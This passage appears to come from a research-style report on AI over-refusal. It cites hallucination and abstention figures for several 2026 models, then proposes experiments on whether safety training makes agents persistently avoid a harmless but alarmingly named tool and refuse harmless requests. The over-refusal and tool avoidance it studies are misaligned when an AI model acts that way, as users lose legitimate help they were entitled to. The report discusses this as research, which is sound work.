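Excess caution is far from universal among the leading models of autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor and 51% for Astra at its highest effort setting, which means Astra still guessed about half the time when it did not know the answer.

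A low hallucination rate does not show that a model is too cautious, either. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on the test, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize abstention. Its published scores imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. It may not have known those answers, or it may have withheld some that it knew. Researchers could find out by making it answer the questions it declined. These figures also concern facts, and a model that readily guesses a date may still refuse a harmless chemistry question.

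### An experiment on lasting errors

Researchers have measured a link between safety training and more refusals, at least in small models. The claim that such a model then stays wrong because it avoids the evidence is an inference from theory. An experiment could test this claim directly by giving one copy of a model safety training and another copy the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

Both copies would then repair a simulated server many times over, with a choice of three tools. The best tool would be harmless but have an alarming name, such as "force purge". The agent could also hand the job back for a small, certain reward. The researchers would vary two things:

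- *Names*: in half the runs, the tools would have random strings as names.
- *Feedback*: in half the runs, the agent would see after each round what every tool would have achieved, and in the others only the result of its own choice.

At the end of each run, they would ask the model what it thought each tool was worth.

If safety training causes a lasting error, the safety-trained copy should ignore the best tool to the end more often than the other copy and underestimate its value. The difference should be largest when the tools have alarming names and disappear when the agent sees every result. If both copies fail equally often, greedy choice or prior beliefs are enough to explain the failures. If the safety-trained copy still avoids the tool after seeing that it works, missing evidence is not the problem, and the copy may have a fixed rule against such tools or a wrong assumption about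 them.

The experiment would need hundreds of runs per condition. Chen and colleagues' trained model gave up on the best arm in about 9% of runs, and at that rate a test of ten runs would show no failures nearly 40% of the time.

In a second part, the researchers would put the safety-trained copy through ten rounds of use and retraining, in two versions. In the first, they would train only on users' ratings of the answers the model gave. In the second, they would also pick a small random sample of refused requests, have reviewers remove the harmful ones, make the model answer the rest, and train on the ratings of those answers. If needless refusals persisted in the first version and declined in the second, the lack of ratings for refused requests would explain why the error persisted.
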